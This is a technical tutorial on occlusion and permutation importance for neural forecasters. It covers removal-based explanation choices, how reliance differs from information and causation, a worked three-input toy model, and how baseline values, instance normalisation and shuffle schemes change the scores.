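# Occlusion and permutation importance for neural forecasters, and what their agreement shows

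## Two ways to score a forecaster's inputs, and what a score can claim

Occlusion and permutation importance are two methods for estimating how much a trained forecasting model depends on each of its inputs. Both corrupt one input, rerun the model, and measure how much the forecast changes or how much less accurate it becomes. Both require only running the model, so they work the same way on a linear regression and a deep neural network. García-García, Hidalgo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* that machine-learning forecasters in economics can outperform classical econometric models but remain hard to audit and to use for policy.

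### Forecasters, windows and test error

A forecaster is a trained model that predicts one or more future values from a window of past values, and a neural forecaster is one that uses a neural network. The input window is the stretch of past values, across all variables, that the model uses for one forecast. Each value in the window has a lag, the number of time steps by which it precedes the forecast. The horizon is the number of future steps the model predicts.

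Long-term forecasts typically cover 96 to 720 steps and use an input window of similar length, according to *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, a survey of small forecasting models (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026). One of its benchmarks, ETTh1, holds 17,420 hourly readings of seven variables from an electricity transformer. A 96-hour window contains 672 numbers. An analyst may want to score each number, all the values at one lag, or a whole variable, and "input" can mean any of these.

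To train a forecaster, developers slide the window along the series one step at a time and pair each window with the values that follow it. They split the series in time order, using the earliest stretch for training, the next for choosing between versions of the model, and the last for testing (12, 4 and 4 months for ETTh1). They also rescale each variable by its mean and standard deviation in the training stretch, so that 0 is the training average. The test error is the error on the last stretch, usually measured as the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the true value, averaged over all variables, future steps and test windows. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their values, so Ait Yahia and colleagues describe the samples as strongly dependent. A thousand test windows therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand unrelated cases would.

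*PAX-TS* (2025), a paper on explaining forecasts by making small changes to the input, distinguishes two ways to get an explanation along with a forecast. Developers can build a model whose structure people can follow directly, or they can apply a separate method to an existing model, which gives a post-hoc explanation. Occlusion and permutation importance are both post-hoc. They explain rather little, since they give one number per input, with no rule and no account of the computation between input and forecast.

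### Occlusion and permutation importance

Occlusion replaces an input with a fixed baseline value, such as zero or the variable's mean or median, and compares the new forecast with the old one. Suppose a forecaster predicts 18 degrees for tomorrow noon, but 16 once the analyst sets the last six hours of pressure to their long-run average. Those six hours then score two degrees for that forecast. Zeiler and Fergus introduced the method in 2014 for image classifiers, where they covered a patch of the image. Occlusion works on a single window, so it suits an analyst studying one surprising forecast. The analyst can also average the result over many windows, or record the change in error where the true outcome is available.

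Permutation importance shuffles an input's values across the test windows and measures the rise in average error. For example, the window for 3 March might receive the pressure readings of 19 June while keeping its own temperatures. The shuffled readings are all real and keep the same overall average and spread, but they no longer belong with the rest of their window or the outcome that followed. Leo Breiman proposed the method in 2001 for random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. Biau and Scornet (2015) explain in *A Random Forest Guided Tour* that rearranging the values of an unimportant variable should not degrade accuracy. The score describes the model's performance over a whole test set and cannot be calculated for a single forecast.

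### The choices behind a removal score

These two methods belong to a large family. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 published explanation methods all work by removing inputs and seeing what changes. They connect this idea with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the nineteenth-century rule for finding a cause by comparing cases that differ in one respect. A network built for 672 numbers cannot run on 671, so each method needs a convention for simulating an input's removal.

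Covert and colleagues define a removal-based explanation by three choices:

- **How to remove the input.** The analyst can overwrite it with a constant, draw a substitute at random, or train a new model that never had it.
- **Which behaviour of the model to measure.** This can be one forecast, the error of one forecast, or the error over a whole dataset.
- **How to summarise the effects.** The simplest way is to remove each input alone and leave the others in place. A costlier way is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an input's contribution over every combination of the other inputs.

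Any option under one heading can be combined with any option under the others, and the three researchers built more than 60 new methods this way. The table shows where occlusion, permutation importance and some related methods fit in the scheme. Conditional importance replaces an input with sampled values that are plausible given the other inputs, and retraining importance compares the model with a new one trained without the input. SHAP is a widely used method based on Shapley values.

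| Method | Removal | Behaviour measured | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zero or another fixed value | One forecast | One input at a time |
| Permutation importance | Random draw from the input's own values | Error over the dataset | One input at a time |
| Conditional importance | Random draw that fits the other inputs | Error over the dataset | One input at a time |
| Retraining importance | New model without the input | Error over the dataset | One input at a time |
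| SHAP | Random draws, with or without regard to the other inputs | One forecast | Shapley value |

Occlusion and permutation importance both score inputs one at a time, but they differ in the other two columns, which cover the model behaviour measured and the value that replaces the input. An analyst can easily remove the first difference by scoring occlusion by the rise in average test error, as permutation importance does. The two methods then differ only in whether they replace the input with a constant or a shuffled value.

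The choice of how to remove an input also matters. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a single prediction among its inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method makes assumptions, and that much of the disagreement between methods comes from differences in how they define an absent input. An absent input can be replaced with random draws that ignore the other inputs or with draws conditioned on them, but the two approaches define the same quantity only when the inputs are mutually independent. Inputs in a time series rarely are, since one hour's temperature is close to the next hour's.

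### Reliance, information and cause

Suppose pressure gets a high score. A reader might conclude that this forecaster relies on pressure, that pressure carries information about the target (the future value the model is trying to predict), or that pressure causes the target to change. These are separate claims. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make them precise by stating what it would take for each one to be false:

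- **Reliance** is absent when the model's output stays the same whatever value the input takes, for every setting of the other inputs. This concerns the model alone. Data do not enter into it.
- **Information** is absent, in the marginal sense, when the input and the target are statistically independent. In the conditional sense it is absent when the input adds nothing to what the other inputs already reveal.
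- **Causation** is absent when someone could set the input to any value by intervention and the distribution of the target would stay the same.

They also define a predictive version of the information claim, in which an input is irrelevant if the best model of a given type does equally well without it. Whether an input is irrelevant then depends on the type of model as well as on the data.

A network can rely on an input that does not cause the outcome and ignore one that does. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in the section *Correlation, causation and forecasting* of their forecasting textbook, note that ice-cream sales can give reasonable forecasts of drownings at a beach resort, because hot days increase both ice-cream eating and swimming. Suppose a lifeguard service trains a network to forecast the afternoon's drownings from the morning's ice-cream sales and temperature, and sales follow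 temperature so closely that the network ends up using sales alone. The network then relies on sales, which carry information about drownings but do not cause them. If the town banned ice cream for a morning, the network would forecast far fewer drownings, even though just as many people would go swimming. Temperature also carries information, and it does cause drownings by bringing people into the water, but this network does not rely on it.

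A second network trained on the same records might have relied on temperature and forecast equally well. Reliance is a property of one fitted model, unlike information and causation, which depend on the world that produced the data.

Occlusion and permutation importance both hold the model fixed and change its inputs, so they most directly measure how much the model relies on each input. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) describes its own permutation-style measure as a study of the causal effect of an intervention on the model's performance. The result is causal in that sense, but the analyst intervenes on the model's input file, not on the weather. A score's faithfulness is how accurately it reports the model's reliance, which is different from its plausibility, or how well it fits what people expect.

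A model's reliance on an input shows that the input carries information about the target only under further assumptions. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. The target is pure noise with variance 1. The two inputs are identical copies of each other, also with variance 1 and unrelated to the target, and the model outputs the first input minus the second. On the original data the output is always zero and the mean squared error is 1. When the first input is shuffled, the copies no longer cancel and the error rises to 3. The first input therefore has a permutation importance of 2, even though it carries no information about the target.

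Ewald and colleagues got a model close to that one when they trained a linear model on simulated data in which one irrelevant input was a noisy copy of another. The fitted model contained 0.36 times the first input minus 0.36 times the second. These terms cancelled on intact data, but permutation importance marked both inputs as relevant. Ewald and colleagues prove that a high score does imply an association between the input and the target if the input is independent of the other inputs once the target is known. Few weather or economic series would meet this condition.

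A score of zero is also weak evidence that an input is uninformative. Many of the forecasters in the survey by Ait Yahia and colleagues predict each variable only from its own past. When such a model forecasts temperature, pressure always scores exactly zero, even if pressure readings would have improved the forecast. An input may also affect the spread of the target but not its average, as a measure of market anxiety might for a share price. The average is the best point forecast (a single number for each future step) under squared error, so an ideal point forecaster does not need that input. A probabilistic forecaster, which *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (2026) defines as one that estimates the whole distribution of future values, would need it.

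Simulations by Raskutti and colleagues support this. In one of their artificial datasets, each input had a near-identical copy, and the model used the average of each pair. Permutation importance gave high scores to both members, although either could be removed with little loss and the copies had no causal effect by design. The scores were right about reliance, since the model's formula contained both inputs, but wrong about what each input adds to the other. Permutation importance is a little awkward to classify because it measures error, which depends on the target, but keeps the model fixed. Raskutti and colleagues relate it to predictive measures in their definitions and group it with measures of functional sensitivity in their simulations.

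The causal claim is the furthest from what either method computes. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with small artificial systems, using a Shapley-based method to score the inputs of a model made of decision trees. One input was an effect of the target and scored high, even though changing it would not have changed the target. Another had a large effect on the target, but only through a second measured input, and it scored low. In forecasting, upstream rain could likewise score low, since a model that already has the reading from a river gauge may gain little from data on the rain that raised it.

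Under special conditions, importance scores can tell us about causal effects. Fisher and colleagues show that if the model is the true average of the outcome given the inputs, its reliance on a treatment breaks down into quantities that causal researchers already study, including the size of the treatment's average effect. Raskutti and colleagues prove that when an input's values are assigned at random, it has no marginal information if and only if it has no causal effect. Neither condition is guaranteed for a network trained on historical records, where the weather was not assigned at random.

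### The toy forecaster

A small invented model makes it possible to calculate scores exactly and compare them with a known truth. The toy forecaster has three inputs:

- A, the latest temperature
- B, a smoothed temperature (an average over recent hours)
- C, the air pressure

Each input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A and B have a correlation of 0.9, as one would expect of a temperature and its own recent average, and C is independent of both. The rule is

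forecast = 0.6A + 0.3B + 0.2C

and the true value equals the forecast plus random noise, independent of the inputs, with mean 0 and variance 0.5. Each test window is a fresh draw, which spares the arithmetic the overlap between real windows. All the numbers follow by calculation from these definitions. No weather station supplied them.

A linear model is a more realistic example than it may seem. Ait Yahia and colleagues report that a one-layer linear forecaster was competitive with far larger networks on the standard benchmarks, and several of the small models that followed are also linear maps.

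The toy forecaster's test error is 0.5, which is all noise, so no other model could do better with these inputs. The forecast has variance 0.814: 0.36 from A, 0.09 from B, 0.04 from C, and 0.324 from A and B moving together. The forecaster accounts for about 62 per cent of the true value's variance, which is 1.314.

In this example, how much the rule relies on an input differs from how much information the input carries. The rule gives A twice the weight of B, yet either one alone is almost as good a guide to the true value as the other, with correlations of 0.76 for A and 0.73 for B. The correlation for C is 0.17. The definitions describe how the numbers vary together but not what causes what, so they leave open what would happen if someone warmed the air. For B the question is odd anyway, since nobody could change an average of recent temperatures without changing the temperatures themselves.

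## Running occlusion on a forecaster

Occlusion requires a trained forecaster, at least one input window and a baseline value. The simpler version measures how much a single forecast changes. The forecast from window x is written f(x).

1. Choose the input to score, such as the last six hours of pressure, and a baseline value for it.
2. Run the forecaster on the intact window and record f(x).
3. Copy the window and overwrite the chosen input with the baseline value. Call the altered window x′.
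4. Run the forecaster on x′ and compute shift = f(x) − f(x′).
5. Return to the intact window and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next input.

A positive shift means the real value produced a higher forecast than the baseline value did. Scoring all 672 numbers in a 96-hour ETTh1 window takes 673 runs.

The second version measures the rise in test error, and it needs the true outcome y for every test window.

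1. Compute the ordinary test error, E = mean of (y − f(x))².
2. Overwrite the same input with the baseline value in every window.
3. Compute the new error, E′ = mean of (y − f(x′))².
4. Compute rise = E′ − E.

The analyst should edit copies of the windows, not the series itself, because windows overlap and a reading that is an input in one window may be the true outcome for another.

A line of algebra connects the two versions. If e is the original forecast error, y − f(x), and s is the shift, then the error after occlusion is e + s. Squaring and averaging gives

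rise = mean of s² + 2 × mean of (e × s)

The second term is zero if the errors are unrelated to the shifts. If it is negative and large enough, the rise is also negative, so the forecaster does better on those windows without the real values.

In the toy forecaster the errors are pure noise, so only the first term remains. With a baseline of 0, occluding A shifts each forecast by 0.6A. The mean square of this shift is 0.36, so the test error rises from 0.50 to 0.86. The same calculation gives a rise of 0.09 for B and 0.04 for C.

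### From images to time series

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply.

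Suresh, Hunt and colleagues (2017) adapted the idea to hospital records in *Clinical Intervention Prediction and Understanding using Deep Networks*. Their network used six hours of intensive-care data to predict whether a patient would start or stop a treatment. They replaced one variable at a time with random numbers between 0 and 1, the range they had scaled the data to, and measured the fall in AUC. AUC measures how well a classifier separates cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The largest fall was 0.30 for predicting when a patient would come off a ventilator and 0.12 for predicting when one would go on.

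Uniform random numbers can be very unlike a variable's real values. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, therefore introduced augmented feature occlusion, which draws each replacement from the variable's own recorded values. They tested both versions on artificial data where they knew which readings mattered, using a score that reaches 1 when an explanation ranks exactly those readings highest. On a simple task, where a spike in one variable set the label, the augmented version scored 0.93 and the uniform version 0.89. On a task with hidden states that changed over time, better replacement values did little to help. The augmented version scored 0.025 and the uniform version 0.023, while a more elaborate method from the same paper scored 0.171.

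Neither version uses a fixed replacement value, so both fit the definition of occlusion only loosely. The augmented version is close to permutation importance applied to a single window.

### What to occlude

Occluding one lag of one variable gives the finest detail, but if the forecaster spreads its weight over many neighbouring lags, each one scores close to zero. Occluding a whole variable avoids this and suits an analyst deciding which sensors to keep, but it does not show which lags matter. Occluding a block of consecutive hours is a compromise, and the analyst has to choose the block's length.

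Occluding several variables together makes sense when they describe the same thing. In the toy forecaster, occluding A and B together raises the error by 0.774, compared with 0.45 for the sum of their separate scores. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) suggests perturbing physically linked weather variables as a group, since changing one alone can break the physical balance between them.

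*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) combines two of these choices. It masks each reading separately, then masks all variables together at each time step, and multiplies the two effects. A reading scores high only if its whole time step also matters. With five variables and 96 hourly lags, this takes 576 altered windows per forecast. In a comparison of eleven methods on electricity and traffic forecasters, WinTSR ranked first on both datasets and ordinary occlusion ranked second. The test masks each method's highest-scoring inputs and measures how much the forecast changes. Occlusion computes nearly the same quantity, so the test probably favors it.

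### Which baseline value

The usual replacement value is zero. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) notes that most explanation software uses a series of zeros, and that such a series is unrealistic. Zero is easier to defend when it has a physical meaning, as in *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026), where a constant zero represents ambient pressure.

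The mean is a natural replacement value for most other variables, but the analyst must decide which mean. *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik, 2020) compared the mean of the current window with the mean of the whole series, using three forecasters on store sales and household electricity. The whole-series mean did better in every case. For one neural network trained on the electricity data, removing the top-ranked 11 per cent of inputs pushed the forecast past a 10 per cent threshold, compared with 18 per cent when the ranking used the window mean. However, the test may have favoured the whole-series mean, because it removed inputs by replacing them with random draws from each variable's overall distribution, which resembles replacing them with that mean.

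The median suits skewed variables. If 10 mm of rain falls one day in five, the mean is 2 mm, a value that never occurs, while the median is 0 mm, the value on most days.

Replacing the temperature with a seasonal mean, such as the average for noon in July, removes only the day's departure from the seasonal norm. With an annual mean, the score would also include the effect of July's ordinary warmth. Repeating the last value before the occluded stretch usually looks plausible in a slowly changing series. But if the temperature has barely changed since then, the score will be near zero however much the forecaster relies on temperature.

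Random draws preserve the variable's natural variation. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, draw a replacement for each variable and time step from a normal distribution with the training mean and variance at that position. Each draw gives a different score, so the analyst has to average over several. Ozyegen and colleagues decided against noise because it can add peaks and slopes, which often matter to a forecast.

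*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) compared common baselines on tabular data with four explanation methods and found that none was consistently best. This is partly because the choice of baseline changes what the scores explain. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) shows this with a network that estimates the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. It did not use occlusion, but its explanation methods need a baseline in the same way. With a baseline of zero, the scores accounted for the full 15.4 degrees that the network estimated for 2022, and much of the deep tropics stood out. With the average of 1850–1880 as the baseline, the scores accounted for the warming since then, and the Himalayas became very important. A score is hard to interpret unless the analyst reports the baseline with it.

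### Horizon, sign and averaging

A forecaster with a 24-hour horizon produces 24 forecasts, and an input can matter for some and not for others. For the electricity forecasters that Islam and Fox studied, scoring every reading against every future hour gives 11,520 scores per window. Averages over the horizon are easier to read, but they can hide an input that matters only for the first hour. Ozyegen and colleagues compute scores separately for each future step before averaging, and suggest giving the nearest steps more weight when those steps matter most to the user.

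Signed shifts show whether a value pushed the forecast up or down, which is useful for a single window, but over many windows they can cancel. In the toy forecaster, the average signed shift is zero for every input, because each input is above its mean as often as below. The average absolute shifts are 0.48 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.16 for C. The inputs rank in the same order as they do by rise in error, but A scores three times as high as C instead of nine times, because squaring exaggerates the differences.

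Taking absolute values also loses information. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations used as a standard small model of chaotic weather. When they summed absolute SHAP scores over the three outputs, the variable y was the most important input. The separate scores for each output showed that most of its importance came from its effect on z alone. An analyst can avoid this loss by keeping the signed scores for each output and averaging absolute values only for an overall ranking.

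### Values at the baseline, and what zero means

An input that already equals the baseline value always scores zero. In a window where A is 0, B is 0.5 and C is −2, a baseline of 0 gives shifts of 0 for A, 0.15 for B and −0.40 for C, although the rule gives A the largest weight. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the baseline has to be a legitimate input value, so a real reading can be the same as the value used to represent a missing one. With the median as the baseline for rainfall, the reading would equal the baseline on most days.

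Whether this is a fault depends on what the analyst wants to know. Higgs and colleagues think a variable near its mean should receive little credit for a forecast's departure from the mean forecast. But low credit does not mean that the forecaster would ignore a change in that variable. Scoring the same window against a second baseline shows the difference between low credit and insensitivity to the variable.

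The effect of replacing an input with zero also depends on whether the analyst does it before or after scaling. Suppose that A began as a temperature with a mean of 12 degrees and a standard deviation of 6, and C as a pressure with a mean of 1,013 hectopascals and a standard deviation of 10. After scaling, zero is the mean of each, and the rises in error are 0.36 and 0.04 as before. If the analyst inserts zeros before scaling, the forecaster receives −2 for A and −101.3 for C. For a baseline b on the scaled inputs, the rise in error is the squared weight times (1 + b²), which gives 1.8 for A and about 410 for C. Pressure now appears over 200 times as important as temperature, only because a pressure of zero is far below any value a weather station records. A later section covers how such off-distribution inputs affect a network.

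The opposite mistake is to assume that zero still means absence after scaling. *Explanation Space* (2024) gives the example of power consumption, where zero in the raw data may mean that nothing is switched on. After each series is rescaled to a mean of zero, zero means average use.

### Forecasters that normalise each window

Many forecasters rescale every window by its own statistics, in addition to any scaling of the dataset. The common version is reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), which is meant to handle series whose level drifts. As *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) defines it, the model subtracts the window's mean from each reading and divides by the window's standard deviation. After the network has run, the model multiplies the output by the same standard deviation and adds the mean back. RevIN also has learned scaling factors, which can be left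 out here. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) describes RevIN as widely used, but finds several of its components redundant or even harmful.

RevIN normalises each variable using its mean and standard deviation over the window. Occluding one stretch of a variable changes both, and so changes every other reading of that variable that the network receives. Suppose a window holds four temperatures and the network outputs half of the first normalised reading. Occluding the last two temperatures can still change the forecast, even though the network gives them no weight.

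| Window | Readings | Mean | Standard deviation | First reading, normalised | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10, 10, 14, 14 | 12 | 2 | −1 | 11 |
| Last two set to 0 | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 | +1 | 7.5 |
| Last two set to the window mean | 10, 10, 12, 12 | 11 | 1 | −1 | 10.5 |

Setting the last two readings to 0 lowers the forecast by 3.5 degrees. The first reading is still 10, but it moves from one standard deviation below the window's mean to one above. Replacing the last two readings with the window's original mean distorts the window less, but it still halves the standard deviation and moves the forecast by half a degree.

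The score of 3.5 is correct for the complete forecaster, because its output depends on the last two readings through the mean. This does not mean that the network has learned to use them. To score the network alone, the analyst can normalise the readings with the original mean and standard deviation, then occlude the last two. The forecast stays at 11, so they score zero.

Occluding a whole variable has a different effect. *FreDN* (2025), a forecasting model that uses RevIN, computes the normalisation statistics separately for each variable. If every reading of a variable is replaced with the same constant, the normalised readings are all zero (ignoring the learned factors), so the choice of constant does not affect the forecasts of other variables. But the variable's own forecast becomes an almost flat line at the constant, because the model adds the constant back at the end. The variable's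 score for its own forecast then mostly measures how far the original forecast was from an arbitrary number.

Some newer models make it possible to remove readings without inventing values to replace them. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (Wen, Gifford and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose forecaster trained with blocks of readings hidden, typically 128 at a time. The model computes the mean and standard deviation from visible readings only, and receives a marker showing which readings are missing. An analyst could mark a stretch as missing, and the gap would resemble those in the training data.

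### Small changes instead of blanks

*PAX-TS* needs no baseline because it raises and lowers the existing values by 1, 5 or 10 per cent. The change tapers off over the two readings on either side to avoid an isolated spike. With a 10 per cent increase, neighbours of similar size rise by about 8 per cent one step away and 4 per cent two steps away. The method then divides the change in the forecast by the distance between the original and altered windows, and averages the results after adjusting their signs for whether the input was raised or lowered. The analyst can score one future step or a property of the whole forecast, such as its maximum or trend.

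For the toy forecaster this recovers the weights. If A is 1, raising it by 10 per cent (0.1) moves the forecast by 0.06, a ratio of 0.6. If A is 0.2, the ratio is still 0.6, but the occlusion score falls from 0.6 to 0.12. PAX-TS therefore measures how sensitive the forecast is to an input, while occlusion measures how much the input's departure from the baseline contributed. These measures can differ greatly. On the Lorenz system, Higgs and colleagues compared gradients, which measure sensitivity, with methods that multiply the gradient by the input or work similarly. The signed scores of the two groups were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02.

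PAX-TS covers seven forecasting methods and ten datasets, with 20 past steps and 20 future ones. For each pairing of method and dataset, it uses a grid to show how every past step affected every future step. The grids were sorted by eye into six patterns. The table leaves out the naive forecast, which is the baseline for the errors. An error of 1 matches the naive forecast, and lower is better.

| Pattern in the grid | Cases | Relative error |
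|---|---|---|
| Regions of positive and negative effect | 5 | 0.29 |
| Diagonals across the window, a sign of seasonality | 12 | 0.42 |
| Diagonals in the last season only | 6 | 0.46 |
| Other or mixed | 5 | 0.71 |
| Last step dominates | 24 | 0.96 |
| Effects almost all of one sign | 8 | 0.97 |

On monthly rainfall, for instance, the most accurate model had clear diagonals twelve months apart, while a much weaker one relied almost entirely on the last reading. Across all cases, though, the link between pattern and accuracy may partly reflect the data. On three of the ten datasets, no model did much better than the naive forecast, and relying on the last value may be the best any model can do there.

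Small changes keep the altered window close to real data, but a 10 per cent change leaves a reading of zero unchanged, so such a reading cannot be tested alone. The formulas also assume a positive series. In early experiments, the ratios were nearly constant across sizes of change, which suggests that the forecasters responded almost linearly within that range. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the forecasters would respond if a reading were far from its actual value or missing.

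## Running permutation importance on a forecaster

Permutation importance requires a trained forecaster and a set of test windows with known outcomes. It replaces values in each test window with values from other test windows, so it needs no baseline value. The analyst instead has to decide which values to move and between which windows.

### The procedure

Each tree in a random forest trains on a random sample of the cases. In *Random Forests*, Breiman used the cases left out of each tree's sample to estimate error without a separate test set. To score an input, he shuffled its values among a tree's left-out cases, measured how much worse the tree predicted them, and averaged over the trees. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) gives a version for any model, which averages over repeated shuffles of the input's values in one test set instead of over trees.

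The score is

importance = error after shuffling − error before shuffling

1. Run the forecaster on the intact test windows and compute the test error, E.
2. Choose an input to score and draw a random order of the test windows.
3. Copy the windows. In each copy, overwrite the chosen input with its values from the window that the random order assigns. Leave the other inputs and the true outcome in place.
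4. Run the forecaster on the altered windows and compute the new error, E′.
5. Compute importance = E′ − E.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the same input with new random orders, and average the results.
7. Return to the intact windows and score the next input.

With 1,000 test windows, six inputs and ten repeats, this takes 61,000 forecasts. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (2022) shows that averaging over every possible shuffle is equivalent, up to a scaling factor, to pairing each window with every other window. That would take 999,000 forecasts per input, so analysts usually use a few random shuffles instead.

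In the toy forecaster, shuffling A moves each forecast by 0.6 times the difference between the real A and the shuffled A. The two values are independent and each has variance 1, so their difference has variance 2. The mean squared shift is 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, so the test error rises from 0.50 to 1.22. The same calculation gives increases of 0.18 for B and 0.08 for C. Each of these permutation scores is twice the occlusion score with a baseline of 0, because shuffled values, unlike a constant, add their own random variation.

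Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, give a formula that leads to the same numbers. If a model adds up separate contributions from its inputs, an input's expected score is twice the difference between its contribution's covariance with the target and its contribution's covariance with the other contributions. The contribution 0.6A has a covariance of 0.522 with the target and 0.162 with 0.3B, so A's expected score is 2 × (0.522 − 0.162) = 0.72. The subtraction removes the part of A's association with the target that runs through B.

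The choice of error measure changes the size of the scores. With root mean squared error (RMSE), the toy scores are 0.40, 0.12 and 0.05, and A's score is about seven times C's instead of nine times. Schulz and Lerch (2021), in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, divide each rise by the error before shuffling to compare forecasts for different hours of the day. On that scale, A scores 144 per cent.

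A score can be negative by chance when the true score is near zero, or because the forecaster learned a relationship that no longer holds in the test period.

### What to shuffle

In a table of unrelated cases, each input has one value per case, so there is only one way to shuffle it. A forecaster's input window holds a sequence of values for each variable, so the analyst can move one value, part of the sequence or all of it.

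| Shuffle | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| One lag, between windows | The other lags of the variable | The lag's continuity with its neighbours, and its link to the other variables and the outcome |
| A stretch of time, between windows | The order of values inside the stretch | Continuity at the edges of the stretch, and its link to the rest of the window and the outcome |
| A variable's whole history, between windows | The order and shape of the entire history | The history's link to the other variables and the outcome |
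| Values within one window | The window's own values, including their mean and spread | Their order, and so any trend, cycle or timing |

In *Time Aggregation and Model Interpretation for Deep Multivariate Longitudinal Patient Outcome Forecasting*, Norgeot, Lituiev and colleagues (2018) scored individual variables at individual time steps in a network that predicted whether a patient's arthritis would be under control at the next visit. They drew each replacement value from the same variable and time step in the training data, and repeated the draw 20 times. Recent time steps were more important than distant ones.

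As with occlusion, scoring single lags can make a smooth variable look unimportant. Suppose a forecaster gives a weight of 0.1 to each of six nearly identical hourly temperatures, each with variance 1. Shuffling one hour gives a score of 0.02, so the six scores add up to 0.12. Shuffling all six as one block gives 0.72, because their changes then reinforce one another.

Moving the whole history as a block keeps each sequence realistic on its own. In *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting*, Choi, Park and Cho (2026) use this method to measure how much a forecaster relies on one series when it predicts another. They replace the series with its history from another test window and average over 16 pairings of windows. The result depends on how many series are replaced at once. On a dataset of 321 electricity series, replacing one other series at a time raised the error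 at the last forecast step by 0.03 per cent on average, while replacing all the others together raised it by 53 per cent.

Shuffling values within a window tests only whether the forecaster uses the order of the readings. A forecaster that only averages its inputs would score zero, however much it relied on them. *OrdShap* (2025) makes the same distinction with a Shapley-based method that gives each reading one score for its value and another for its position in the sequence. Shuffling within a window also suits forecasters that use reversible instance normalisation, because it leaves the window's mean and standard deviation unchanged, whereas every other shuffle in the table can change them.

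### Values from the wrong season

Shuffling across a full year of test windows puts July temperatures into January windows. The forecaster may then receive 28 degrees with snow on the ground, a combination absent from its training data. Hourly data have a similar problem, because shuffling can put noon sunshine into a window that ends at midnight.

Even if the forecaster handles such windows sensibly, the score includes the ordinary effect of the season, as it does when occlusion uses an annual mean. Shuffling only among windows from the same month and hour removes that effect. If the season accounts for 80 per cent of the variance of A in the toy forecaster, a full shuffle still gives 0.72, but the restricted shuffle gives 0.36 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.144. Both numbers are correct, but readers need to know which shuffle was used to interpret them.

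Restricting the shuffle also leaves fewer windows to swap with. In one year of daily data, each January window has only 30 others from the same month, and most of the nearest ones overlap with it. A replacement from the next day may differ so little from the original that the importance score comes out too low.

### The two-step shuffle for weather ensembles

Weather services make an ensemble forecast by running a physical model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Researchers train neural networks to correct the ensemble's systematic errors. Each input to such a network can have a value for every day, weather station and ensemble run, so permutation importance can shuffle its values across any of the three.

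In *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, Feik, Lerch and Stühmer (2024) shuffle an input in two steps. They first swap whole days of values, then mix the values within each day among stations and runs. For example, the pressure values for 3 March might all come from 19 June, each from a random station and run. This breaks the input's link to date, place and run, but each station's identifier still appears equally often each day.

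A neural network corrected temperature forecasts at 122 European stations. Three temperature inputs together accounted for about 62 per cent of the total importance for both one-day and five-day forecasts, although the split among them varied substantially.

Höhlein, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Postprocessing of Ensemble Weather Forecasts Using Permutation-invariant Neural Networks*, checked whether the order of the runs matters. One version of their shuffle assigned the new values to runs at random, and the other kept the original ranking, so that the warmest run stayed the warmest. The two versions gave nearly the same scores. They then sorted the cases by ensemble mean into 100 bins and shuffled only within each bin, which nearly preserves the mean but scrambles the finer detail. Keeping the mean preserved most of the accuracy for many of the secondary inputs to the wind-gust networks,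 but no single summary statistic was enough for the ensemble's own gust forecast.

### TIME: testing windows and order

Sood and Craven's method, Temporal Importance Model Explanation (TIME), combines several of these shuffles and adds a significance test. For each variable, it proceeds as follows:

1. Swap the variable's whole history between cases and test whether the error rises.
2. If it does, search for the stretch of time that matters. The search finds the longest stretch at the start of the history, and then at the end, that contributes almost nothing when swapped. What remains is the important window.
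3. Swap the important window between cases and test whether the error rises.
4. If it does, shuffle the values inside that window and test whether their order matters.

The test compares the original error with the error after each of many shuffles:

p = (number of shuffles with error no higher than the original + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

A small p means that shuffling almost always made the model worse. With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/51, or about 0.02. Testing many variables would produce some false positives by chance, so TIME applies a correction meant to keep the expected share of false positives among its findings below a chosen level. These experiments set that level at 10 per cent.

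Sood and Craven tested TIME on 100 artificial classifiers, each with ten variables, five of them relevant. TIME found 93 per cent of the relevant variables, and 4 per cent of its findings were false. Ordinary permutation of single time steps found 84 per cent, with 16 per cent false, and took four times as long. Ordinary permutation was given the true number of relevant variables, which helped it somewhat. But the artificial data suited TIME, because each relevant variable mattered during one unbroken stretch, as the method assumes.

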